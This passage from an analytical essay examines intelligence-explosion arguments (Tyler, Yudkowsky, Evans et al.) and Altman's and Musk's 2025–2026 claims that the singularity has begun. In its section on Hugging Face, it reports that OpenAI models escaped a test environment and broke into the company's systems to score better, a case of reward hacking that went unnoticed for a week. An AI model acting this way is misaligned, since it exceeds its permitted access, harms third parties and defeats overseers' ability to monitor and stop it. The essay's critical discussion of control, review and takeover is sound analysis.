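Tyler points out that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or make one without sophisticated machinery. His most detailed example is programming. When he started, he wrote in machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out, and spent much of his time saving space on a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory. By the time of the essay, software translated readable programming languages into machine code, managed memory, looked for errors and ran tests. It also did much of the refactoring, or reorganising a program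 without changing what it does. Tyler expected machines to take over more and more of the remaining work, including changes to their own code.

Tyler argues that the real designer of computers is a network of people and machines, and that both the machines and the links between people keep getting better. This answers the obvious objection that the designer isn't improving because the people who design computers are no cleverer than their grandparents. An unsigned blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), makes the same argument about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The post is a reply to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which returns to his series of ever-shorter doublings, though he called the extrapolation naive. The series assumes that human researchers work at a constant speed. The blogger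 objected that they never had, because education, software and computers had been improving them all along.

That correction is fair, but it raises a problem for Tyler. If better computers had been speeding up chip design for decades, each doubling should have come sooner than the last. Instead, the doubling time stayed at about two years and later lengthened. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers did help engineers design chips, but the work became harder at least as fast as the tools improved.

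Tyler also described companies as self-improving systems. A company can easily upgrade its software but not its employees' brains, so it replaces the employees with machines one job at a time. Meanwhile, it can use people wherever they are still better, and it has legal rights that a robot lacks. He expected the dominant AI systems of the future to grow out of organisations such as Google, the investment firm Bridgewater and the US National Security Agency, which had all built up large stores of private software. Stross compared corporations with AI to warn about their goals, whereas Tyler was interested in how they change.

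In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler also used Google to argue against a datable takeoff. He asked when takeoff should be said to begin for a company that contains both people and machines. If it began in 1996, Google had been improving itself for fifteen years by the time he wrote, with little sign of advanced machine intelligence. This makes the starting point look arbitrary, as he intended. It also shows that an organisation can improve itself for a long time without anything Good would have recognised as an explosion.

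Tyler uses "explosion" more loosely. In the video version of his essay, he defines it as exponential growth from a chain reaction and says that this one has lasted for millions of years. His evidence includes Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution over 500 million years ago. Moravec contrasted this with robot controllers, whose processing power doubled every year or two. But Felten's savings account, which pays 1 per cent a year, also grows exponentially, and much faster than the brains did. Natural selection enlarged those brains, so the early part of the record isn't a case of self-design either. Tyler suggests that animals accelerated the process by using their intelligence to choose mates, which is at most a very weak form of design.

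In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler dismissed the term as marketing and complained that Hanson was pandering to pseudoscience by applying it to the industrial revolution. In *The Singularity is Nonsense* he argued, as Kelly did, that exponential curves have no special date. He still expected extremely rapid progress and found the prospect alarming, but he objected to the idea that it would begin suddenly when machines reached human level. He argued that there is no single human level, because people differ widely and machines are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Machines had already overtaken people at chess and at factoring large numbers, and he expected other abilities to follow one by one.

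### An explosion made of groups

Tyler describes one long explosion, but Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a series of separate ones in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which makes theirs an account of a recurring condition. The three co-authors work with a Google research team, and James Evans, a sociologist, joined Farrell and Shalizi in describing large AI models as social technologies. They argue that intelligence has always belonged to groups, and that each earlier explosion came from a new kind of group, not from better individual brains. They reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it has godlike intelligence.

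Evans and colleagues take primates as their first case, writing that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. They rely on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of it. His finding is about brain size rather than intelligence, and later researchers have disputed it. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and two colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Even if Dunbar is right, the example fits the argument badly, because he holds that life in larger groups favoured animals with bigger brains. A bigger brain is the kind of individual improvement that Evans and colleagues say the earlier explosions did not involve.

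Human language is a better example for Evans and colleagues. It made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of this shared knowledge in institutions that outlast their members. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy, and conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Shalizi makes a weaker claim about markets and bureaucracies, which he doesn't consider intelligent in the human sense.

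A ratchet can preserve gains without speeding up new ones. People had language for at least tens of thousands of years before they farmed, and Hanson estimates that the economy of that era took about 250,000 years to double. Hanson measured the size of each jump, but Evans and colleagues give no growth rate, date or threshold for any of their earlier explosions, so readers can't tell what would disqualify a proposed explosion.

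Their newest evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. In a study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the written steps often resemble a conversation between people with different views. One passage gives an answer, another raises an objection, and a later one reconciles the two. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose, and they concluded that the conversation helps cause the improvement. They also report that the pattern becomes more common when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

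If this holds for other models, it is good evidence that argument helps solve problems, whether or not several people take part. It isn't evidence of self-improvement, because a model that checks its answer to a mathematics problem more carefully hasn't built a better model. The comparison with a society also doesn't imply separate minds, since a single person can write both sides of a debate, and the models learned from a vast amount of text in which people argue.

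Evans and colleagues see something closer to a feedback process in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent with a difficult problem can start copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. The copies can then do the same. The paper describes OpenClaw, a platform for running agents that stay on a user's computer, and Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages, as "embryonic glimpses" of a world in which billions of people and agents interact.

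The paper is less clear about timing. Its title refers to the "next" intelligence explosion, and Evans and colleagues write that any such explosion will grow out of eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. Yet in the last paragraph they write that the explosion is "already here", in reasoning models, in jobs that combine people with AI and in agents that are beginning to copy themselves. These statements are compatible if the new kind of group exists now and its large effects are still to come. But then only an early form of the cause has arrived, and calling it the explosion assumes that the effects will follow.

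They insist on many minds instead of one partly because they worry that policies to prevent a single runaway machine may be aimed at something that will never exist. They would put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. They want similar roles for AI, including government systems that audit those of private companies. This may be sensible whatever the pace of progress. But a large population of agents could still improve itself very quickly, so even if the next explosion is social, it won't necessarily be slow or easy to control.

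### Feedback that fades and feedback that runs away

Yudkowsky's report supplies the distinction that both accounts lack. Yudkowsky asks how much extra intelligence a system gains for the intelligence it puts into improving itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The critical quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron count rose and then levelled off after each pull. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold.

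Neutrons had also been releasing more neutrons before the final pull, but k had been below one and was now slightly above it. Like the earlier readings, Tyler's examples of machines that help to design machines show that a loop exists, but not how strong it is.

The 2008 online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky opened with loops of this kind. Hanson noted that tools can help improve one another in a cycle. He thought such bursts of improvement usually ran out quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. One of his examples was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had his team deliberately build tools that would make them better at building tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse and text with clickable links, years ahead of everyone else. The inventions later spread around the world, but the team never pulled away from the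 rest of the industry. Yudkowsky thought this was because the loop was too weak, since a better mouse does little to improve the mind that designs the next tool.

The reactor also shows that a loop's speed depends on its delays as well as its strength. Fermi's k was 1.0006, but about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the slower breakdown of fragments of split atoms. Without those, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. Raising k by about 0.6 per cent, even gradually, would have let the reaction grow without waiting for them. The neutron count would then have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

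Yudkowsky says explicitly that this is not an argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. He uses it to separate three possibilities for AI:

- **k below one.** Useful discoveries may become so hard to find that returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. With logarithms to base 10, a machine that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gets back 3. If it reinvests those as well, it gets 3.0013. Even millions of machines as able as von Neumann would achieve little more than one. Yudkowsky calls this an intelligence fizzle.
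- **k slightly above one.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with people constantly reinvesting what they discover. AI would join this process and speed it up gradually as it became cheaper, perhaps until the economy doubled in a month to a year. Yudkowsky calls this combustion and attributes the general view to Hanson.
- **k well above one, with short delays.** A machine could rewrite its own software or obtain more hardware at once, without waiting for a new chip factory. Only this case is an intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's sense.

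Tyler's account fits the second case best. He uses "explosion" for what Yudkowsky calls combustion. Economic growth has been steady or slowing over the last half-century, which supports Tyler's account as a description of the present.

Yudkowsky argues that this record is a poor guide to the future. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they couldn't enlarge, speed up or rewire. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself. The blogger's appeal to education and culture doesn't remove this difference, but the difference shows only that machines could reinvest in something that people couldn't, not that the returns would be large. As evidence about returns, Yudkowsky cites human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He admits that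 his short version of this argument is greatly oversimplified. The argument also concerns how hard it was to improve brains through natural selection, and software engineers may face quite different obstacles.

Yudkowsky imagined a machine that could predict the structures of proteins only after it had improved itself enormously. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google's DeepMind, largely solved that problem for single proteins without any ability to redesign itself. Machines have overtaken people unevenly, as Tyler expected, but this does not settle whether the overall speed must also rise smoothly.

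### What happens when the last people leave

Tyler asked whether progress would suddenly speed up once slow humans were out of the loop, and answered "Probably not." He had two reasons. Programs he called "code wizards" would by then be writing most of the code, so progress would already be fast. People would also keep reviewing the machines' work, but less often as they came to trust it.

Simple arithmetic shows a gap in the first reason. Suppose one round of improvement takes people 100 days, and machines learn to do 95 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need five days for the rest, so the work goes 20 times faster. In general, if a share *a* of the work becomes instantaneous and people do the rest at their old speed, total speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

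Real machines take some time to do their share. If they do it *s* times as fast as people would, the factor is 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*). The table gives this factor for instant machines and for two more realistic speeds.

| Share of the work done by machines | Instant machines | Machines 1,000 times as fast as people | Machines 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
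| 80% | 5 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 1,000 | 10 |

Rapid progress so far doesn't imply that the last step in automation will have a small effect. If machines worked instantly, automating the first 80 per cent of the work would make the whole process five times as fast, and going from 95 to 99 per cent would multiply its speed by five again. If machines are a thousand times as fast as people, a process that is 99 per cent automated is already 91 times as fast as it was without automation, and automating the last 1 per cent still multiplies its speed by eleven. If machines are only ten times as fast as people, that last step increases the speed by less than a tenth.

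This is also why machines can overtake people one skill at a time and still have a sudden effect. When a round of work needs ten skills in turn and machines have mastered nine, people still limit the speed of the whole round at the tenth, until machines master it too.

Tyler's second reason is better. Suppose machines work a thousand times as fast and the last human task is a one-day review of each round. If people review only every tenth round, the average speed rises from about 91 to about 500 times the original. If they review only every hundredth, it exceeds 900. The increase takes as long as people take to relax the reviews, so there is no jump on the day they stop altogether. But each review then has to cover ten or a hundred times as much work, and a company racing its competitors might drop the reviews within weeks. What Tyler calls the "controlled ascent" in his talk on takeoff is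 a prediction about what people will choose, and the technology does not guarantee it.

The formula assumes that the human part of each round stays the same size. If more people share that part, or if engineers redesign the process to need fewer human decisions, the speed can exceed the limit. *a* is a share of the original working time, so a laboratory's figure for the share of its code that AI writes can't be used as *a*. Tyler noted that computers already wrote most of the world's machine code, but programming hadn't become many times faster as a result, since people still took a long time to decide what a program should do.

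People aren't the only slow part. Tyler objected to Yudkowsky's shrinking series of doublings, arguing that progress also depends on experiments in the physical world. If a round of work that once took 100 days now takes five, with four spent waiting for experiments or new chips and one on human work, removing the people raises the speed only from 20 times the original to 25. In that case Tyler is right, however fast the machines are. Some work has no such delay. Scientific American cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself inside a computer, and within days beat earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. AI research lies between Go and chemistry, because researchers can test many ideas in software but need a lot of computing time for the large ones.

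A machine that can do the whole job also changes the number of workers. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who doubted that a takeoff would be fast, had argued that the first AI able to do computer science would add only one scientist to the field. Tyler answered that its owners could copy it. This is a good answer to Hall, but it weakens Tyler's own case, because the number of people limits how many copies are useful only while each copy needs some of a person's time. After that, the only limit is the supply of computers, and the change could come quite suddenly.

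Removing people shortens each round and may let more rounds run at once, but the process is an explosion only if k is above one. If k is below one, faster machines only make the process end sooner. Tyler's smooth path and Yudkowsky's sudden one both depend on returns that neither writer could measure. In 2025 the head of a leading AI company announced that the takeoff had started.

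## Altman and Musk say it has begun, 2025 to 2026

Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his blog, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he wrote that humanity was still only "close to building" superintelligence. He conceded that robots weren't yet walking the streets, that people still died of disease, and that the world seemed much less weird than it should at such a time. He spent a good part of the essay explaining why a singularity might feel ordinary to the people living through it.

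Thirteen months later Altman dropped the qualifications and told an interviewer that people were now in the singularity. Elon Musk had been posting much the same thing since January 2026. Neither man has defined the singularity precisely enough for the claim to be tested, so readers have to infer from their reasons what would make it true. Altman's essay gives the most reasons.

### The reasons in Altman's essay

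Altman started from what AI could already do, writing that recent systems were "smarter than people in many ways" and greatly increased their users' output. Some scientists, he wrote, said they were two or three times as productive as before. He added that "in some big sense" ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it. This standard measures how many people rely on a system rather than how intelligent it is, so an electricity grid would also count as more powerful than any human.

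Altman's main reason was a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He thought this was the most significant use of advanced AI, since doing a decade's research in a year, or a month, would obviously change the rate of progress. He called what was happening in 2025 "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that it wasn't the same as an AI system updating its own code with no human help. By calling it larval, he also implied that it would develop further. Without that forecast, the claim is that researchers were using AI tools to build better AI, which is close to what Tyler had said about programming tools around 2009. Such a loop can die out or accelerate, depending on how much each round of improvement helps with the next, and Altman gave no figure for this.

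He described two more loops. In the first, which was already happening in 2025, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. In the second, which had not begun, people would build the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods, and those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots. If the robot population doubled every year, a million would become a billion in ten years. Hanson also thought machines that replace the workforce were the most likely cause of the next jump in economic growth, so the part of the essay closest to a singularity of speed is one that Altman placed in the future.

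"Started" is a strong word for these developments. The self-improvement Altman describes as larval is well short of Bostrom's crossover, the point where AI supplies most of the inputs to its own growth. Whether the takeoff had begun depends on whether systems that beat people at many tasks but failed at easier ones count as roughly human-level.

Altman explained why nobody felt a rupture by saying that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. He said people went very quickly from being amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a beautiful novel. People do adjust this way, but they do it with other technologies too. In April 1970, nine months after the first Moon landing, the American television networks chose not to carry a live broadcast from the crew of Apollo 13. Habit could explain why a real singularity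 felt ordinary, but life would also feel ordinary if nothing exceptional were happening.

He also wrote that the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is "one smooth curve". Kelly had already shown that an exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so this can't be a reason to think 2025 was special. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth likewise called it a very bad idea to treat the steepness ahead as evidence of a critical point.

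The smooth curve also conflicts with the essay's first sentence, because a smooth curve has no boundary to cross. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* quotes Yudkowsky's list of three schools. Altman took his opening image from the school called "Event Horizon" and his reassurance from another, whose strong claim is that change follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise prediction.

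### How the dated forecasts have fared

The essay makes dated forecasts, which is unusual for an account that treats the singularity as already under way. Altman wrote that 2025 had brought agents that could do real cognitive work, that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

He was right about 2026, at least in mathematics. In July an AI model from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a certain measure of how a function built from polynomials stretches space is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. Mathematicians can check a proposed counterexample by direct calculation, so they didn't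 need to trust the company. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called it "a big day" after the result was checked.

OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that the company had verified them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the answer matters. TechCentral also cites a declaration in which more than 3,300 researchers warned against announcing such results in press releases and blog posts instead of submitting them to peer review.

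In September OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, a solution to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, treats the problem as solved and says the AI took 88 hours. Even if mathematicians found a gap in that proof, the Jacobian counterexample would still fulfil the forecast.

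The forecast was also fairly easy to meet, because Altman didn't say how novel the insights would be, how much people would help or how many fields would benefit. On a loose reading, the systems he expected in 2026 already existed when he published. A month earlier, in May 2025, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system could multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers in 48 steps, where the best general method had needed 49.

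His forecast for 2027 has a year left to run and is even vaguer, because factory robots have been doing tasks in the real world since the 1960s. The Indian Express reported it as a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by 2027, which is more than he wrote. If he meant a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar building and do whatever job is needed, the forecast would be a real test. In the summer of 2026, Seth found AI very good at coding and mathematical proofs but weak at common-sense reasoning and physical tasks, which suggests that it still had some way to go.

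A correct forecast for 2026 is evidence that Altman judges the pace of AI well. But Kurzweil, who still expected the singularity in 2045, could have made the same forecast, so mathematical discoveries in 2026 can't settle whether the world passed an event horizon in 2025.

### Three men and one word

Musk declared the singularity before Altman did. Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), a personal blog, dates his post "We have entered the Singularity" to 4 January 2026. He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", according to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site sharply critical of him. In 2024 he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would arrive by 2025. When it didn't, he moved the date to 2026. So in January, by his account, the singularity had begun but human-level AI was still to come, the reverse of the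 order Good and Vinge described.

A few days later Musk came closer to defining the singularity. In a podcast interview with Peter Diamandis, reported by LaPresse (2026) on 7 January, he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". At the end of the month he applied the term to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On Friday 30 January an investor, Bill Lee, posted "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day Musk described Moltbook as "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Ma noted that people may have written some of Moltbook's most sensational posts themselves, or prompted their agents to write them.

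In the same post Musk remarked that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. He was right, since the figure is around one part in twenty trillion. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to match the Sun's output. On that scale, nearly any year in human history would count as very early.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, chose a more modest image. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he told the audience at Google's developer conference on 19 May. The image suggests that the singularity is still ahead, but a few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". The following week he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that his terms had been "a little bit provocative" because he wanted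 governments and economists to prepare. He still expected AGI around 2030, or possibly in 2029. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, he predicted that people would realise in ten years' time that they had been in the foothills.

Hassabis was also the most precise of the three about self-improvement. He told Axios that AI systems were not yet getting better on their own. He saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. Altman had called this same process larval and concluded from it that the takeoff had started, while Hassabis concluded that the climb was about to begin, so they disagreed more about terminology than about the machines.

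Musk returned to the subject on 22 July with "We are in the Singularity", a reply to a post about recent advances in AI. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. "This is the moment." Some reports wrongly said Musk was agreeing with Altman, whose remark came out later. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman recalls that he and his colleagues used to discuss the idea at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expects the result to be "hugely positive". According to The Indian Express, he told the interviewer that there had been no single tipping point, which again leaves it unclear where the event horizon of the year before lay.

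By early August, Musk had added a reason. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes his post: "AI is already superhuman at many things." Computers were already superhuman at some tasks long before then. One beat the world chess champion in 1997, and they had surpassed people at arithmetic decades earlier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoided the term "singularity" and spoke of "the AI exponential". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

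### The incident at Hugging Face

In mid-July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attempt to do better on the test. The incident made the July statements sound more plausible than similar statements had in January. OpenAI disclosed its part a few days before the podcast came out.

James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and cited the break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology writer and executive, told TechCentral that some people define the singularity as the point at which AI breaks free of "our orbit", and he thought the incident meant that point had arrived. Both relied on the idea of a loss of control, which is part of many definitions of the singularity, and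 nobody at OpenAI had intended the models to leave the test environment.

Brian Jackson, research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, partly agreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that escaping and getting out of control would be part of the singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Neither of those happened, since the models were working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called the behaviour reward hacking, the usual term for finding an unintended way to get a high score.

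Other critics blamed the people running the test. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science that OpenAI had failed to isolate its models properly, as engineers routinely do for health records and automated trading. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, added that OpenAI had run the test without its ordinary safeguards. He thought it unreasonable to call a system uncontrollable if it needed that much help from people.

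The argument about goals is weaker than it seems, because Good's reasoning doesn't require a machine to have goals of its own. He hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and an obedient machine told to design a better one would also set off the intelligence explosion he described. The stronger reason to reject the incident as evidence is that the models broke into a company's systems but didn't improve themselves or build a successor.

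Jackson's point about shutting the models down also has a limit, because people can switch off a system only if they notice what it is doing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source only days later. TechCentral wrote that nobody intervened because for a week nobody knew. The incident was therefore a real but temporary loss of control.

### Which singularity the critics had in mind

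When a journalist asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said "No, and nor does Altman," meaning that Altman didn't believe it either. He pointed out that in June Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good argument if the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, because the explosion would be caused by AI doing AI research, which Altman forecast for nearly two years after he said the singularity had begun. If the word means a long era with no sharp beginning, as it seems to in the essay, Altman could consistently hold both opinions, but he would be claiming much less than most listeners understood.

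"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about AI risk. He told Popular Science that in the singularity, machines take over science and engineering, and progress then becomes too fast for people to keep up. He sees a small version of this in AI research, where even experts no longer know the state of the art. But experts could also fall behind if people wrote all the papers, so falling behind is not enough to meet his definition, which also requires machines to be doing the research.

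Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, was the only critic to go through the definitions one at a time. He complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, and that as far as he knew nobody but him had asked. He then tried several meanings:

- **Growth beyond human control.** Marcus wrote that people "can still perfectly well shut this stuff off" and mostly don't because of greed.
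- **Merging with machines.** Nobody yet has the brain-computer links that Kurzweil's more recent definition requires.
- **A future nobody can foresee.** He didn't think the world had reached this point, but he offered little support beyond another person's post on X.
- **Good's ultraintelligent machine.** Marcus had drawn up ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should manage, such as writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, current systems could do no more than two.

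He also pointed to companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now quietly rehiring. This counts against the claim that AI has transformed the economy, but it has little bearing on Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few laboratories while employers elsewhere were still rehiring. The ten tasks are better evidence. He counted in July, before OpenAI's claim about the Navier-Stokes equations, and anyone repeating the count would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a discovery of that rank. Even a machine that managed three or four of the ten would be far from surpassing the best people at everything.

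Marcus did not expect superintelligence this decade, and he doubted that people would ever look back on a single magic moment. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer word. Using it does carry little risk of being wrong, because it would fit almost any date in the years before a singularity.

*Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026) objects that an AI model can't yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter, because normal use leaves it unchanged once its developers have finished training it. Two of the university's professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, also join Tyler in rejecting the idea that machines are climbing towards people on a single ladder of intelligence.

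### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Nick Bostrom, who took the metaphor more seriously than the other critics, compared the present to falling into a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that the traveller will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet find that "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is like that, people may be unable to tell when they cross it. Kelly's insiders fail to notice because they lack the right concepts, but Bostrom's traveller notices no change despite understanding black holes.

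Bostrom did not say that the crossing had happened. He judged by the mechanisms that would drive a singularity rather than by how life feels, and he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He also thought current systems lacked an important ability, continual learning. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A recruit who forgot everything each night would struggle to run a long research project, however clever he was.

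Physicists locate a real event horizon in a similar way. For a black hole that doesn't rotate or grow, its distance from the centre is

r = 2GM/c²

where M is the mass of the black hole, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This comes to about three kilometres for every solar mass. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about four million Suns, so its horizon is roughly twelve million kilometres out. A traveller who knew these figures could calculate when he was about to cross, although he would feel nothing. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI. Altman wrote that the horizon was behind us, but he didn't say what he had measured.

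In a black hole, the singularity is at the centre and the event horizon is a surface outside it. A traveller who has crossed the horizon has not yet reached the singularity but can no longer avoid it. Taken literally, Altman's 2025 statement meant that the singularity was ahead and inevitable, and his 2026 statement meant that it had arrived. Musk confused these two claims when he compared the singularity itself to an event horizon.

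The event horizon metaphor suits the subject because a horizon's position depends partly on the future. Light from inside it can never escape, so if more matter is going to fall in later, the horizon is already further out than the present mass implies, and light that seems to be escaping may already be trapped. No measurement made today can fix the boundary exactly. Similarly, whether people had passed a point of no return by June 2025 depends partly on what they decide to do afterwards.

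### What "no return" would require

In his 2025 essay, Altman predicted what AI would do in the next two years and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He is therefore unlikely to have used "event horizon" to mean a limit of prediction, as Princeton CITP does when it calls the singularity "a cultural event horizon". Musk said explicitly that he meant a point of no return. Irreversibility is also part of Kurzweil's 2005 definition, quoted by Transpolitica, in which human life will be "irreversibly transformed".

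Technological change is often irreversible in the sense that people don't forget how to build useful things, and the main methods of training AI models are now public knowledge. But people don't have to use what they know. Physicists have known how to build nuclear weapons since 1945, yet the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

Dependence is a stronger form. A city can't give up electricity without people dying, and an economy might come to rely on AI as heavily. If hospitals, banks and power companies recovered within hours of losing their AI systems, people could still give up AI, whereas a collapse lasting weeks would suggest that they couldn't. Dependence on today's systems still wouldn't force anyone to build more intelligent ones.

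An event horizon in Musk's sense needs more than either of these. AI would have to keep advancing towards superintelligence whatever people did, and the best evidence would be a serious attempt to stop it that failed. Other evidence would be machines that could pay for their own computers, repair them and keep the power on, which is what Jackson meant by sustaining themselves. Rapid improvement is not evidence of this, because people can sometimes stop a runaway process, as Fermi's team did when it shut down his first reactor.

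People might also be unable to stop for social reasons, even if every machine had an off switch. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam. This kind of deadlock can last a long time, but governments have ended some. In 1987 they agreed to phase down the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, although each manufacturer had a reason to keep making them as long as its competitors did.

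Altman and Musk have since treated the future of AI as something people can change. In September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that Altman backed the proposal and Musk wrote "Dario is right". A traveller inside a black hole cannot slow down enough to survive, so anyone who calls for a slowdown must think that the horizon is still ahead or that the metaphor is wrong. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety work. The pause is good evidence that one company can temporarily stop part of its work, but not that the whole industry could.

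In October, Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado based on a report in The Information. Governments might create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, or the leading laboratories might merge into a joint research centre. In the third future, which he called terrible, a single company would develop an AI capable of recursive self-improvement and use it to shut out its competitors. Altman had announced the singularity three months earlier, but he now described recursive self-improvement, its usual cause, as one of several possibilities.

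He went further on 30 November, when he wrote on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The same day, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability thresholds in a company post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman also rejected a gradual handover of control to AI, according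 to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

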